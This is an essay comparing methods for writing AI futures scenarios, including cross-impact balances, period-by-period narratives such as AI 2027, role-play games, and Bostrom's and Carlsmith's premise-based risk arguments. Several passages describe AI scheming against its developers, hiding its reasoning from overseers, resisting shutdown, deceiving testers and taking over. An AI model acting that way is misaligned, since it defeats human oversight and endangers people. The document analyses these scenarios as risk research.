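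*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, varies its scenarios along two axes, which are whether automated research speeds up AI progress or progress stays gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. A grid with these axes would have four scenarios, but the set has five, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. In Plateau, for example, progress slows in 2026, and the scenario ends either with cheap, useful AI in everyday life or with a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using downloadable models.

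The two axes mainly help readers navigate the scenarios. CFG began with 25 factors, chosen because they could change major decisions about AI. It then dropped those it judged to be mainly causes or consequences of others. For instance, it dropped job losses because they largely depend on how autonomous AI systems are. That left nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, with 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

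CFG reduced its list much as GO-Science had, by looking for pairs of values that could not go together instead of judging every combination as a whole. Both drew on a method called *general morphological analysis*. Checking pairs saves a lot of work, because each new uncertainty multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly.

| Uncertainties | Combinations | Pairs of values to compare |
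|---|---|---|
| 2, with two values each | 4 | 4 |
| 5, with two values each | 32 | 40 |
| 9, with two values each | 512 | 144 |
| 14, with 47 values in all | 15,116,544 | about 1,000 |

The shortcut also means that one mistake can eliminate many combinations. CFG rejected every future in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy but nobody has automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. It reasoned that AI would not become a national security priority without automated research. But two governments could easily race because each expected the other to automate research first.

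CFG also rejected a combination of three values: one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. It argued that the first two could not both be true under present conditions. But by CFG's own definitions, both could be true if the leader were Chinese, so in removing contradictory combinations, CFG also removed a future that many governments would want to consider.

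CFG left out some combinations for reasons unrelated to coherence. For example, it thought it plausible that people could publish powerful models without anyone misusing them on a large scale, but it excluded this future because misuse matters more to policymakers. Authors should state whether they left a future out of the finished set because they thought it impossible, unlikely or just less interesting.

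The set in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian et al., 2022) is at the complicated end, with 14 dimensions, including how quickly AI capabilities change, which region leads and how far AI companies coordinate on safety. The dimensions' 47 possible values make 15,116,544 combinations, too many to read one by one. Kilian and his co-authors instead asked experts what they expected on each dimension and used a computer to find four scenarios that best matched clusters in the answers. They called these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

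Extra dimensions let analysts find effects that appear only in combination. Convergence Analysis discusses a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose five dimensions produced 486 combinations. This was too many to reason through, so they mostly examined one dimension at a time, which can mislead. For example, if analysts consider only timing, AGI in twenty years may seem better than AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare. But if it turns out to be easy to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, AGI in five years could be better, since people would get the benefits sooner.

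The most obvious drawback of using many dimensions is the number of judgements required. Experts who have to make a thousand comparisons won't think hard about each one. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at around four to six dimensions, depending on how many values each can take.

Adding dimensions also makes the final choice of scenarios more important. Readers can't use many more than five scenarios, however many combinations the analysts start with, so GO-Science kept five of 32, while Kilian and his co-authors kept four of 15 million. When so few are kept, the rule for choosing them matters more than the list of dimensions. Kilian and his co-authors followed experts' expectations, so their results can predict the future only as well as those experts can, as Convergence Analysis notes. The rule also suits exploration badly, because it tends to pass over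 the unexpected combinations that a search through 15 million should be able to find.

### Cross-impact balances

The simplest form of morphological analysis tests whether two things could be true together. But many things that can be true together don't remain so. Shops can fight a price war and make large profits in the same month, but not for ten years.

*Cross-impact balance analysis* takes account of such pressures. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains the method, which dates from 2001. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. For any scenario, the analyst adds up the effects of its states on each possible state of every factor. The scenario is consistent if each of its states scores at least as high as every other state of the same factor.

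In symbols, let C_ij(k, l) be the effect that state k of factor i has on state l of factor j, and let z_i be the state of factor i in the scenario. The score of state l of factor j is

θ_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l),

and the scenario is consistent if θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l) for every factor j and every state l.

This example uses three factors with two states each. AI progress is fast or slow, there are few or many frontier developers, and cooperation between countries is low or high. The table gives some invented judgements.

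| Effect of | on fast progress | on few developers | on low cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast progress | – | +2 | +2 |
| slow progress | – | −1 | −2 |
| few developers | +1 | – | −1 |
| many developers | −1 | – | +1 |
| low cooperation | +2 | +1 | – |
| high cooperation | −1 | 0 | – |

The effect on the opposite state has the same size and the opposite sign. Fast progress scores +2 towards few developers and −2 towards many, because latecomers can't catch up. Low cooperation promotes fast progress because rival countries race each other. Having few developers slightly hinders low cooperation because fewer parties have to agree.

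One scenario combines fast progress, few developers and low cooperation. Fast progress scores +1 from few developers and +2 from low cooperation, or +3 in total, while slow progress scores −3. Few developers scores 2 + 1 = +3, and low cooperation scores 2 − 1 = +1. Each state scores higher than its opposite, so the scenario is consistent.

If we change cooperation to high, fast progress and few developers still give low cooperation a score of +1, so high cooperation gets the lower score, −1. If countries did cooperate in such a world, the other two factors would push them towards rivalry.

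The next table gives the score of each chosen state in all eight combinations. Because opposite states have opposite scores, a state passes if it scores zero or more.

| Progress / developers / cooperation | Progress | Developers | Cooperation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast / few / low | +3 | +3 | +1 | yes |
| fast / few / high | 0 | +2 | −1 | no |
| fast / many / low | +1 | −3 | +3 | no |
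| fast / many / high | −2 | −2 | −3 | no |
| slow / few / low | −3 | 0 | −3 | no |
| slow / few / high | 0 | −1 | +3 | no |
| slow / many / low | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| slow / many / high | +2 | +1 | +1 | yes |

Only two combinations are consistent. In one, a few companies advance quickly while their countries compete, and in the other, many companies advance slowly while their countries cooperate.

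Suppose an expert objects that fast progress could frighten governments into an agreement as easily as into a race, and the team changes its effect on low cooperation from +2 to 0. In the first scenario, low cooperation now scores 0 − 1 = −1, which is below the score for high cooperation, so the scenario is no longer consistent. Fast progress with few developers and high cooperation becomes consistent instead, and the slow scenario is unaffected. Changing one number out of twelve would mean that a foreign ministry previously told to expect rivalry whenever progress is fast would be told to expect cooperation. If the team had compromised on +1, both fast scenarios would have been consistent. Analysts who use the method should vary the judgements they are least sure of and report which scenarios remain consistent.

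The replacement scenario is also only what Weimer-Jehle calls a marginal consistent scenario, because fast and slow progress both score zero in it. Any further evidence favouring slow progress would rule it out.

Weimer-Jehle also describes a way to follow an inconsistent scenario until it stops changing. The analyst switches every factor to its highest-scoring state, recalculates the scores and repeats. With the original numbers, fast/many/high becomes slow/few/low, then fast/few/high, then fast/few/low, and stays there. If ties leave a factor unchanged, six of the eight combinations end at fast/few/low and two at slow/many/high. Treating these counts as chances of 75 and 25 per cent would assume that all eight starting points are equally likely, which is the mistake Dator made with his four futures. Other rules for switching can also give different counts.

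The method is most useful when the effects are too interconnected to trace unaided. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence each other's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray, two of the five, hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. Their opinions match because of the people who influence them both, and an author writing the story by intuition could easily miss this.

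The basic method adds up separate effects, so low cooperation has the same effect on progress whether there are two developers or twenty. If a race speeds up research only when many companies take part, the analyst has to build that combination into the factors.

The method also needs judgements in both directions, since the effect of progress on cooperation differs from the effect of cooperation on progress. The 47 values used by Kilian and his co-authors would require about 2,000 judgements. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses simulated experts, which makes large numbers of judgements easier to collect. It also notes that analysts can list every consistent scenario only when there are fairly few combinations. It runs the system many times from 2025 to 2050 with random variation. Each run gives one path, and analysts can see which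 scenarios hold up when the world departs from the experts' judgements. This is a sensible check, but random variation around those judgements may not reveal a mistake that all the simulated experts share, such as a wrong view of how governments react to fast progress.

Analysts can also use cross-impact balances to check a set of scenarios that someone else has written. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) did this in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They checked the emission scenarios published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These scenarios, which climate researchers used widely, were built around four storylines that roughly combined either economic or environmental priorities with either global or regional development.

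Schweizer and Kriegler scored the four storylines for consistency and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. The storylines differed widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

The gap mattered because high emissions are what people planning flood defences most need to consider. Checking each of the four storylines separately would not have revealed it, since the problem was what the set left out. The result depends on the judgements in the matrix, and consistency doesn't make a future probable, but it still showed that the IPCC needed a better reason for giving that kind of future so little space.

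## Writing one detailed path forward in time

In a detailed path, the events leading to the outcome matter as much as the outcome itself. The writer has to decide who did what in March, why they did it, and how their rivals had responded by June. A scenario that describes the world in 2030 can be useful even if it includes little about 2028.

### The period-by-period method

The usual method has five steps:

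1. Describe the present, with figures where they exist.
2. Write the next period, which may be a year or a month.
3. Treat that period as if it had really happened, and ask what each company, government and group of people would do next.
4. Write the following period, and carry on to the end.
5. Throw the draft away and start again.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the middle of this procedure. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He points out that most authors decide how a story will end and then arrange events to get there, whereas real events run from past to future. Working forwards makes it harder to steer towards a favourite conclusion, but an author who expects disaster can still bias each step slightly towards it.

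The first step is harder than it looks. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2022 people would be willing to pay for chatbots, and the day after posting he learned that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year.

The third step takes the most thought. Suppose a company in the scenario releases a model in January that can do a junior accountant's job. To write the events of February, the author has to work out whether accountancy firms will hire fewer graduates, whether rival companies will rush out their own models, and whether tax offices will accept returns that no person has checked. If the firms hire fewer graduates, they will be short of senior accountants some years later, and the author has to remember this when writing about those years.

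Always choosing the most likely next step may not produce the most likely path. Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of subsidising AI research and a 40 per cent chance of restricting it. A subsidy would lead to one of three equally likely events, while restriction would have a 90 per cent chance of leading to one particular event. An author who always chooses the most likely next step would pick the subsidy and then one of the three events, a path with a probability of 20 per cent. The path through restriction to its most likely outcome has a probability of 36 per cent.

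The same habit leaves out surprises. If each of ten periods has a one in five chance of a major shock, each period is most likely to be calm, but the chance that all ten are calm is only about 11 per cent. An author who wants a realistic number of shocks has to add some deliberately or roll dice to decide.

Starting the scenario again helps because, by writing the later periods, the writer learns what the earlier ones needed to include. If the scenario relies on a huge data centre in 2027, somebody has to find a site and a power supply for it in 2025.

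### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote this story for a workshop on such vignettes. In it, technology companies train large models on images and video as well as text, and by 2023 excitement about chatbots is "insane". It fades in 2024 because many products disappoint, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025, AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts do, and developers care more about letting models run longer before they answer than about making them bigger. AI assistants finally do useful work in 2026. By then AI-powered propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into four territories, and chatbots have learned to talk about their feelings in whatever way their users reward.

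Some of the story is based on trends. For computing costs, Kokotajlo adjusted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Better methods cut the cost of training a model tenfold by 2025 and cheaper computing cuts it tenfold again, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. The "Christian Coalition" that Mormons set up in the story, with its own email client, social network and payment processor, has no basis as solid as this.

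Kokotajlo admitted that many steps in his story seemed implausible to him, and that he kept them because he couldn't think of better ones. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to be a better forecaster, but a critic can show that a particular step was badly reasoned without having written a rival story.

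Daniel Kokotajlo had meant to continue *What 2026 looks like* until the story reached a final outcome, such as extinction or utopia. AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and he stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult to write. In a note he added later, he worried that readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found the story reasonable without noticing that its events, if they happened, would be strong evidence of a takeover soon. Writing a path through to its outcome makes the author work out where its events lead, which readers can miss even if they agree with every year.

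### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text in a livelier style. The team says it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-play, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives looser figures of more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. People who read a draft don't necessarily support the scenario, and those thanked include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI.

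In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. China pools its AI companies' resources in 2026 and steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team finds signs that it is secretly working against the company. The leading Chinese developer is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal, cover much of the land with factories and solar panels, and kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AI that people can oversee, leaving a small group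 of executives and officials with enormous power.

The AI Futures Project says it first wrote the race ending, in which everyone dies, without aiming for either outcome. It added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It explains in a footnote that this was harder, because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. So only the race ending comes from the forward method. The slowdown ending is closer to backcasting, and its inclusion is no reason to think it equally likely. Some of the group's recommendations came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes what Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

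AI 2027 uses shorter periods as events speed up, covering 2025 and 2026 in blocks of about four months and 2027 month by month. It describes the story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it says AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

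They also calculate how long some periods should last. To estimate the gap between an AI that outperforms the best human coders and one that outperforms the best human AI researchers, they first guess that people working without AI help would need 3.5 years, or 42 months. They then assume that AI makes the research 5 times faster at the start of this gap and 25 times faster at the end. If x is the fraction of the gap already crossed, the speed-up is 5·5ˣ, and the time needed is

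42 × ∫₀¹ dx / (5·5ˣ) ≈ 4.2 months.

The gap in the story is five months. If AI instead made research only 2 times faster at the start and 10 times faster at the end, the same formula would give more than ten months, and the superhuman researcher would arrive in early 2028. (The authors use a separate model for the arrival of the superhuman coder, which has had sharp critics of its own.)

A path this detailed takes a lot of work to change. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been "annoying".

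Writing the story changed some of its writers' minds. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says the work persuaded him that AI hacking will frighten people before AI bioterrorism does, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding.

### Separating evidence from invention

Confident narration makes a guess sound as certain as a measurement. One passage of *AI 2027*, set in mid-2026, contains three quite different kinds of claim in a few sentences.

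| What happens | Kind of claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, equal to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and double the figure a year earlier. | Trend | The authors' estimate of the year's supply: 450,000 from smuggling, 800,000 from the Chinese firm Huawei and 250,000 from legal imports, all in H100 equivalents |
| China's leader distrusts software companies, but he makes the country's AI developers share their ideas and computing power. | Judgement about incentives | China has too few chips to divide among rivals, and hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can't ignore the race. |
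| A giant new data centre goes up at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with secure housing for researchers. | Invented detail | The site has plenty of electricity, but so do others. |

The race ending depends more on a guess about what China's leader will decide than on the itemised count of chips. If the data centre were somewhere else, nothing later in the story would have to change. If the chip estimate were somewhat too high, China would be a few more months behind. But if China's leader left the companies to compete with each other, the leading Chinese developer might be too weak to seem a threat, and OpenBrain's executives would lose their main reason for refusing to pause in the autumn of 2027.

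AI 2027 labels some of its details as guesses, such as the form of OpenBrain's contract with the American military, which it gives without any confidence and for the sake of concreteness. It treats another assumption as much more important. In the story, AI systems stop reasoning in English in 2027 and start to think in long lists of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if they kept reasoning mostly honestly in English, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The story therefore depends on this assumption, and more scenarios should identify their essential assumptions this clearly.

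Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found a weakness in the third step of the method. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the race ending gives the attacking AI extraordinary technology but leaves people to defend themselves with roughly what they have today. He thinks people in a world with such technology would also have far better protection against engineered diseases. This is a good objection to the ending as written, but better defences wouldn't save humanity if they depended on AI that was working with the attacker, so it matters whether people would have any strong AI they could trust.

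An author can respond to criticism like this by changing the disputed assumption and rewriting the path. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and has written variants itself. In one, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind, because the lead at the start of 2026 looked smaller than in the original story. If several such variants end the same way, the conclusion doesn't depend on the changed assumption.

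### Hanson's alternative: one premise and a lot of economics

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson starts from one technical premise, that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. Each emulation, or em, has the memories and skills of the person whose brain the engineers scanned. Hanson uses standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to work out what this would mean for nearly every part of life. He describes the ems' world by topic rather than as a story, with topics including wages, cities, love lives and religions.

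Hanson derives ems' wages from supply and demand. Suppose an em lawyer earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $9 an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. Human wages don't usually fall like this, because training another lawyer takes years. Hanson concludes that most ems earn just enough to keep running and spend most of their time at work. Since employers can have as many copies of the best lawyer as they want, they have little use for the second best. He therefore expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people.

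Hanson argues from the speed of light that ems who work together would crowd into a few very dense cities. An em with more hardware can think faster, and he expects a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the world. That delay hardly disturbs a human conversation, but to a typical em it would feel like more than a minute. Across a city 30 kilometres wide, the delay would feel like a tenth of a second.

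Many critics reject the premise, and their case has strengthened since 2016. Companies have built AI that does a lot of cognitive work without copying anyone's brain, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson can fairly reply that a condition that looks unlikely doesn't refute a conditional analysis, but readers then have less reason to care about the results.

Alexander, reviewing the book on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, complained that Hanson's future wasn't strange enough. Once minds are software, he argued, their owners will edit them and remove whatever doesn't help at work, until little that is human remains. Research on human love and religion would then be no guide. Hanson answers that brains are so complex and poorly understood that engineers could at first copy them and adjust them slightly, but not redesign them. He also expects the age of em to last only a year or two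 before something else replaces it. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because two years at a thousand times human speed would give the ems two thousand years to think, and some of them would surely use that time to work out how to edit minds.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, argued that the owners of ems would choose unusually docile people to copy and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson replied that docility isn't what makes people most productive, since many jobs need initiative. Both could be right about different jobs. The cost of labour follows clearly from the economics of copying, but whether an em owns itself depends on law and politics. Caplan also found Hanson's growth rates unbelievable and doubted that ems would be conscious. Whether they are conscious matters a great deal to whether their lives have value, but has hardly any effect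 on their wages.

Some of Hanson's conclusions hold even if his premise is false. His argument about wages assumes only that workers are cheap to copy, so it applies to any AI that can fully replace a person in a job. Signal delays affect any fast software whose parts have to communicate. But his claims about ems' love lives depend on ems being copies of people.

### Role-play

A single author writing a detailed path has to decide what every actor does, so the president, the chief executive and the spy may all end up reasoning like the author. In role-play, different people make these decisions.

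EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* describes the basic form as an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through what each of them would do, usually with a facilitator. To explore the future, the facilitator describes a starting situation and gives each player a role with its own goals. The players negotiate, openly or privately, and say what they will do. The facilitator then decides what happens as a result, sometimes by rolling dice, and moves the scenario forward in time, so the record of the session is a detailed path that several people created together.

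Avin surveyed methods for exploring AI futures and concluded that realistic role-play was getting too little attention. He and researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University then developed a game, *Intelligence Rising*. Players run governments and AI companies, choose policies and invest in research that leads to new technologies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge says the game should let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions", and lists five versions, including an online game and an educational board game.

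*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between developers made the game world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

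These are facilitators' observations, made without a control group. The designers also wrote the rules, including which technologies players can develop and how dangerous they are. A pattern that appears in 43 games could therefore come from how people behave or from the rules. Another 43 games with the same rules would leave both explanations possible, but changing the rules could separate them.

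The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. This makes the race closer than in the published story, where China has stolen only the previous model. The organisers start there because they think it is the last point at which the story is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures.

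Most sessions end with superintelligence. Governments sometimes pay so little attention that they leave the leading company in charge. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. Cyberattacks happen in every session, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions end in a third world war.

The differences between sessions are more informative than the similarities. Players who begin with a superhuman coder and a successful theft will naturally build superintelligence and attack each other's computers, so those results mostly reflect the starting assumptions. But if the same start can lead to a world war or to a government that barely reacts, a single path from April 2027 onwards deserves little confidence. An author can also use the sessions to check particular steps. For example, if the president in the story defers to the company but most players in that role refuse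 to, the author should reconsider that step.

Avin warns that the results depend heavily on the players' expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session.

### Do role-players predict real decisions?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, tested role-play on real conflicts whose outcomes they already knew. In one, artists had occupied part of a museum to demand financial support from their government. Participants read a disguised description of a conflict and a short list of decisions that might have ended it. Some chose the decision they thought most likely, which the researchers call unaided judgement. Others acted out the dispute in groups, playing the people involved, and the researchers counted each group's decision as its forecast.

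*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared forecasts from students who used unaided judgement, students who role-played and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Students might be poor judges of conflicts, so *The Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested experts' unaided judgement. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) asked people to imagine being each party and work out what it would do, without acting out the roles.

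| Study | Conflicts | Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 2002 | 6 | Students, unaided | 28% |
| | | Game theorists | 37% |
| | | Students in role-play | 64% |
| Green and Armstrong, 2007 | 8 | Students, unaided | 29% |
| | | Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Green and Armstrong, 2011 | 9 | Experts thinking through the roles | 31% |
| | | Students thinking through the roles | 33% |
| | | Students in role-play | 60% |

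In the two later studies, random guessing would have been right about 28 per cent of the time. Experts did hardly better, while students who acted out the conflict were right about twice as often.

In the experiment, people who only thought through the roles did barely better than guessing. This is a problem for anyone writing a path alone, because the third step of the period-by-period method asks the author to do much the same thing. What seems to help is the interaction itself, in which people have to respond to offers and threats they didn't expect.

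The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Green's 2002 study included 158 role-plays, but they covered only six conflicts, and a method that happens to suit two or three of them will look good overall. The role-plays also used about six people per forecast, compared with fewer than two for unaided judgement, so some of the advantage could come from having more people involved. The researchers wrote the descriptions knowing how each conflict had ended, so they could have inadvertently given clues to the outcome.

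Role-players in an AI exercise also face a harder task. Nobody gives them a short list that contains the right answer. A student can imagine being a nurse in a pay dispute, but no one has been president while AI was taking over its own development. Role-players must also predict many decisions in a row, and if they were right about each one 60 per cent of the time, they would get all of the first five right only about 8 per cent of the time.

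## Building an argument from premises

Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on which company first copies workers cheaply, or when. Other arguments from premises can apply to just as many possible futures, but a single false premise can undermine their conclusion in all of them.

### "Superintelligence"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set out the argument that many later writers on AI risk have developed or attacked. Its main premises are roughly these:

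1. People will probably be able to build a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly everything that matters.
2. The first one could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
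5. It is hard to give a machine a goal that would still be good for people if the machine pursued it with great power.

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. By premise 4, it has a reason to take metal and electricity that people need, and to stop anyone switching it off. By premise 2, it could succeed. By premise 3, its intelligence need not lead it to drop such a pointless goal, and by premise 5, its makers could easily have made such a mistake. Tests might not reveal the mistake, because a system that needs people to release it has a reason to behave well until they do. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence.

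Bostrom's argument doesn't specify who builds the system, when or how, so showing that a particular story about 2035 is implausible does not refute it. He considers several methods, including software, brain emulation and genetic selection for intelligence. His case for premise 1 rests partly on physical comparisons between brains and computers, some of which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) repeats. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

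Premise 2 limits the argument's scope, however. If many systems of similar ability improve together, none may ever get a decisive lead, and Bostrom would need another reason to think people would lose control.

The argument also has gaps between its premises. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Even if intelligent machines could have any goal, most might in practice have goals close to the ones their makers intended, so the conclusion depends heavily on premise 5. The list above also leaves implicit the premise that superhuman systems will pursue goals at all, which Grace (2022) puts first in her outline of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

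Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematical theorems linking goals to power-seeking. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of these theorems as evidence. Even a sound theorem about most possible goals would not establish which goals training tends to produce, since developers don't pick goals at random.

### Carlsmith's six premises

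Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He keeps Bostrom's idea that agents with the wrong goals have reasons to seek power, but he doesn't assume a sudden takeoff or a single dominant system. He gives each premise a probability, so readers can see where they disagree with him.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what gaining power over people would do for them. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

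| By 2070: | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but which still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
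| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research, and invites readers to substitute their own. For the second, he argues that many useful tasks seem to require planning and a broad understanding of the world. He uses "incentives" in a weak sense, in which there are incentives to make flammable tables if people want tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can make. He gives a 20 per cent chance that companies will manage without APS systems, perhaps by combining many specialised systems.

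Premise 3 is harder to judge. Developers select systems that do well in tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, so Carlsmith expects a fully safe system to be very difficult to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and developers can restrict those. He also expects tests to catch many problems unless the system deceives its testers, and he isn't sure how common this would be.

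The damage in premise 4 is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react, but he doubts that every developer would be careful enough. Premise 5 requires a much greater failure. He points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that humans have largely not been cloned, so people might restrain AI too. He spends the least time on premise 6, which would be false if, for instance, the AI systems created a good future themselves.

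The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Small changes in the premises can produce a rise of that size. If premises 3 and 5 both go from 40 to 60 per cent, the answer becomes 11.6 per cent. If both fall to 20 per cent, it becomes 1.3 per cent, about a ninth as much. Either pair of figures would be hard to prove unreasonable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Because the range is so wide, the breakdown into premises is more useful than the total.

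### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. People like to seem reasonably uncertain about each step of an argument, so they tend to give each one a probability near 50 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of n steps then gives about 1/2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and about 1.6 per cent for six. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares suspects that Carlsmith commits this fallacy.

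There is nothing wrong with multiplying conditional probabilities. The mistake is to choose the later ones without properly assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose four steps all depend on whether governments are competent, and an analyst thinks competence and incompetence equally likely. Each step has a 90 per cent chance if governments are incompetent and a 10 per cent chance if they are competent. Judged alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying those figures gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The correct answer is

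0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 per cent. Once the first step has happened, governments are probably incompetent, so the chance of the second step is already 82 per cent.

Carlsmith agrees that such links exist and suggests making the common cause a premise of its own. But he argues that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. His example is the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. In the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires.

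Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. He tried to keep his figures consistent between versions, so the match isn't an independent check. Soares also made up figures for both versions, and got 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six. That supports his complaint, since he was watching for the fallacy and still got a lower answer from the longer list.

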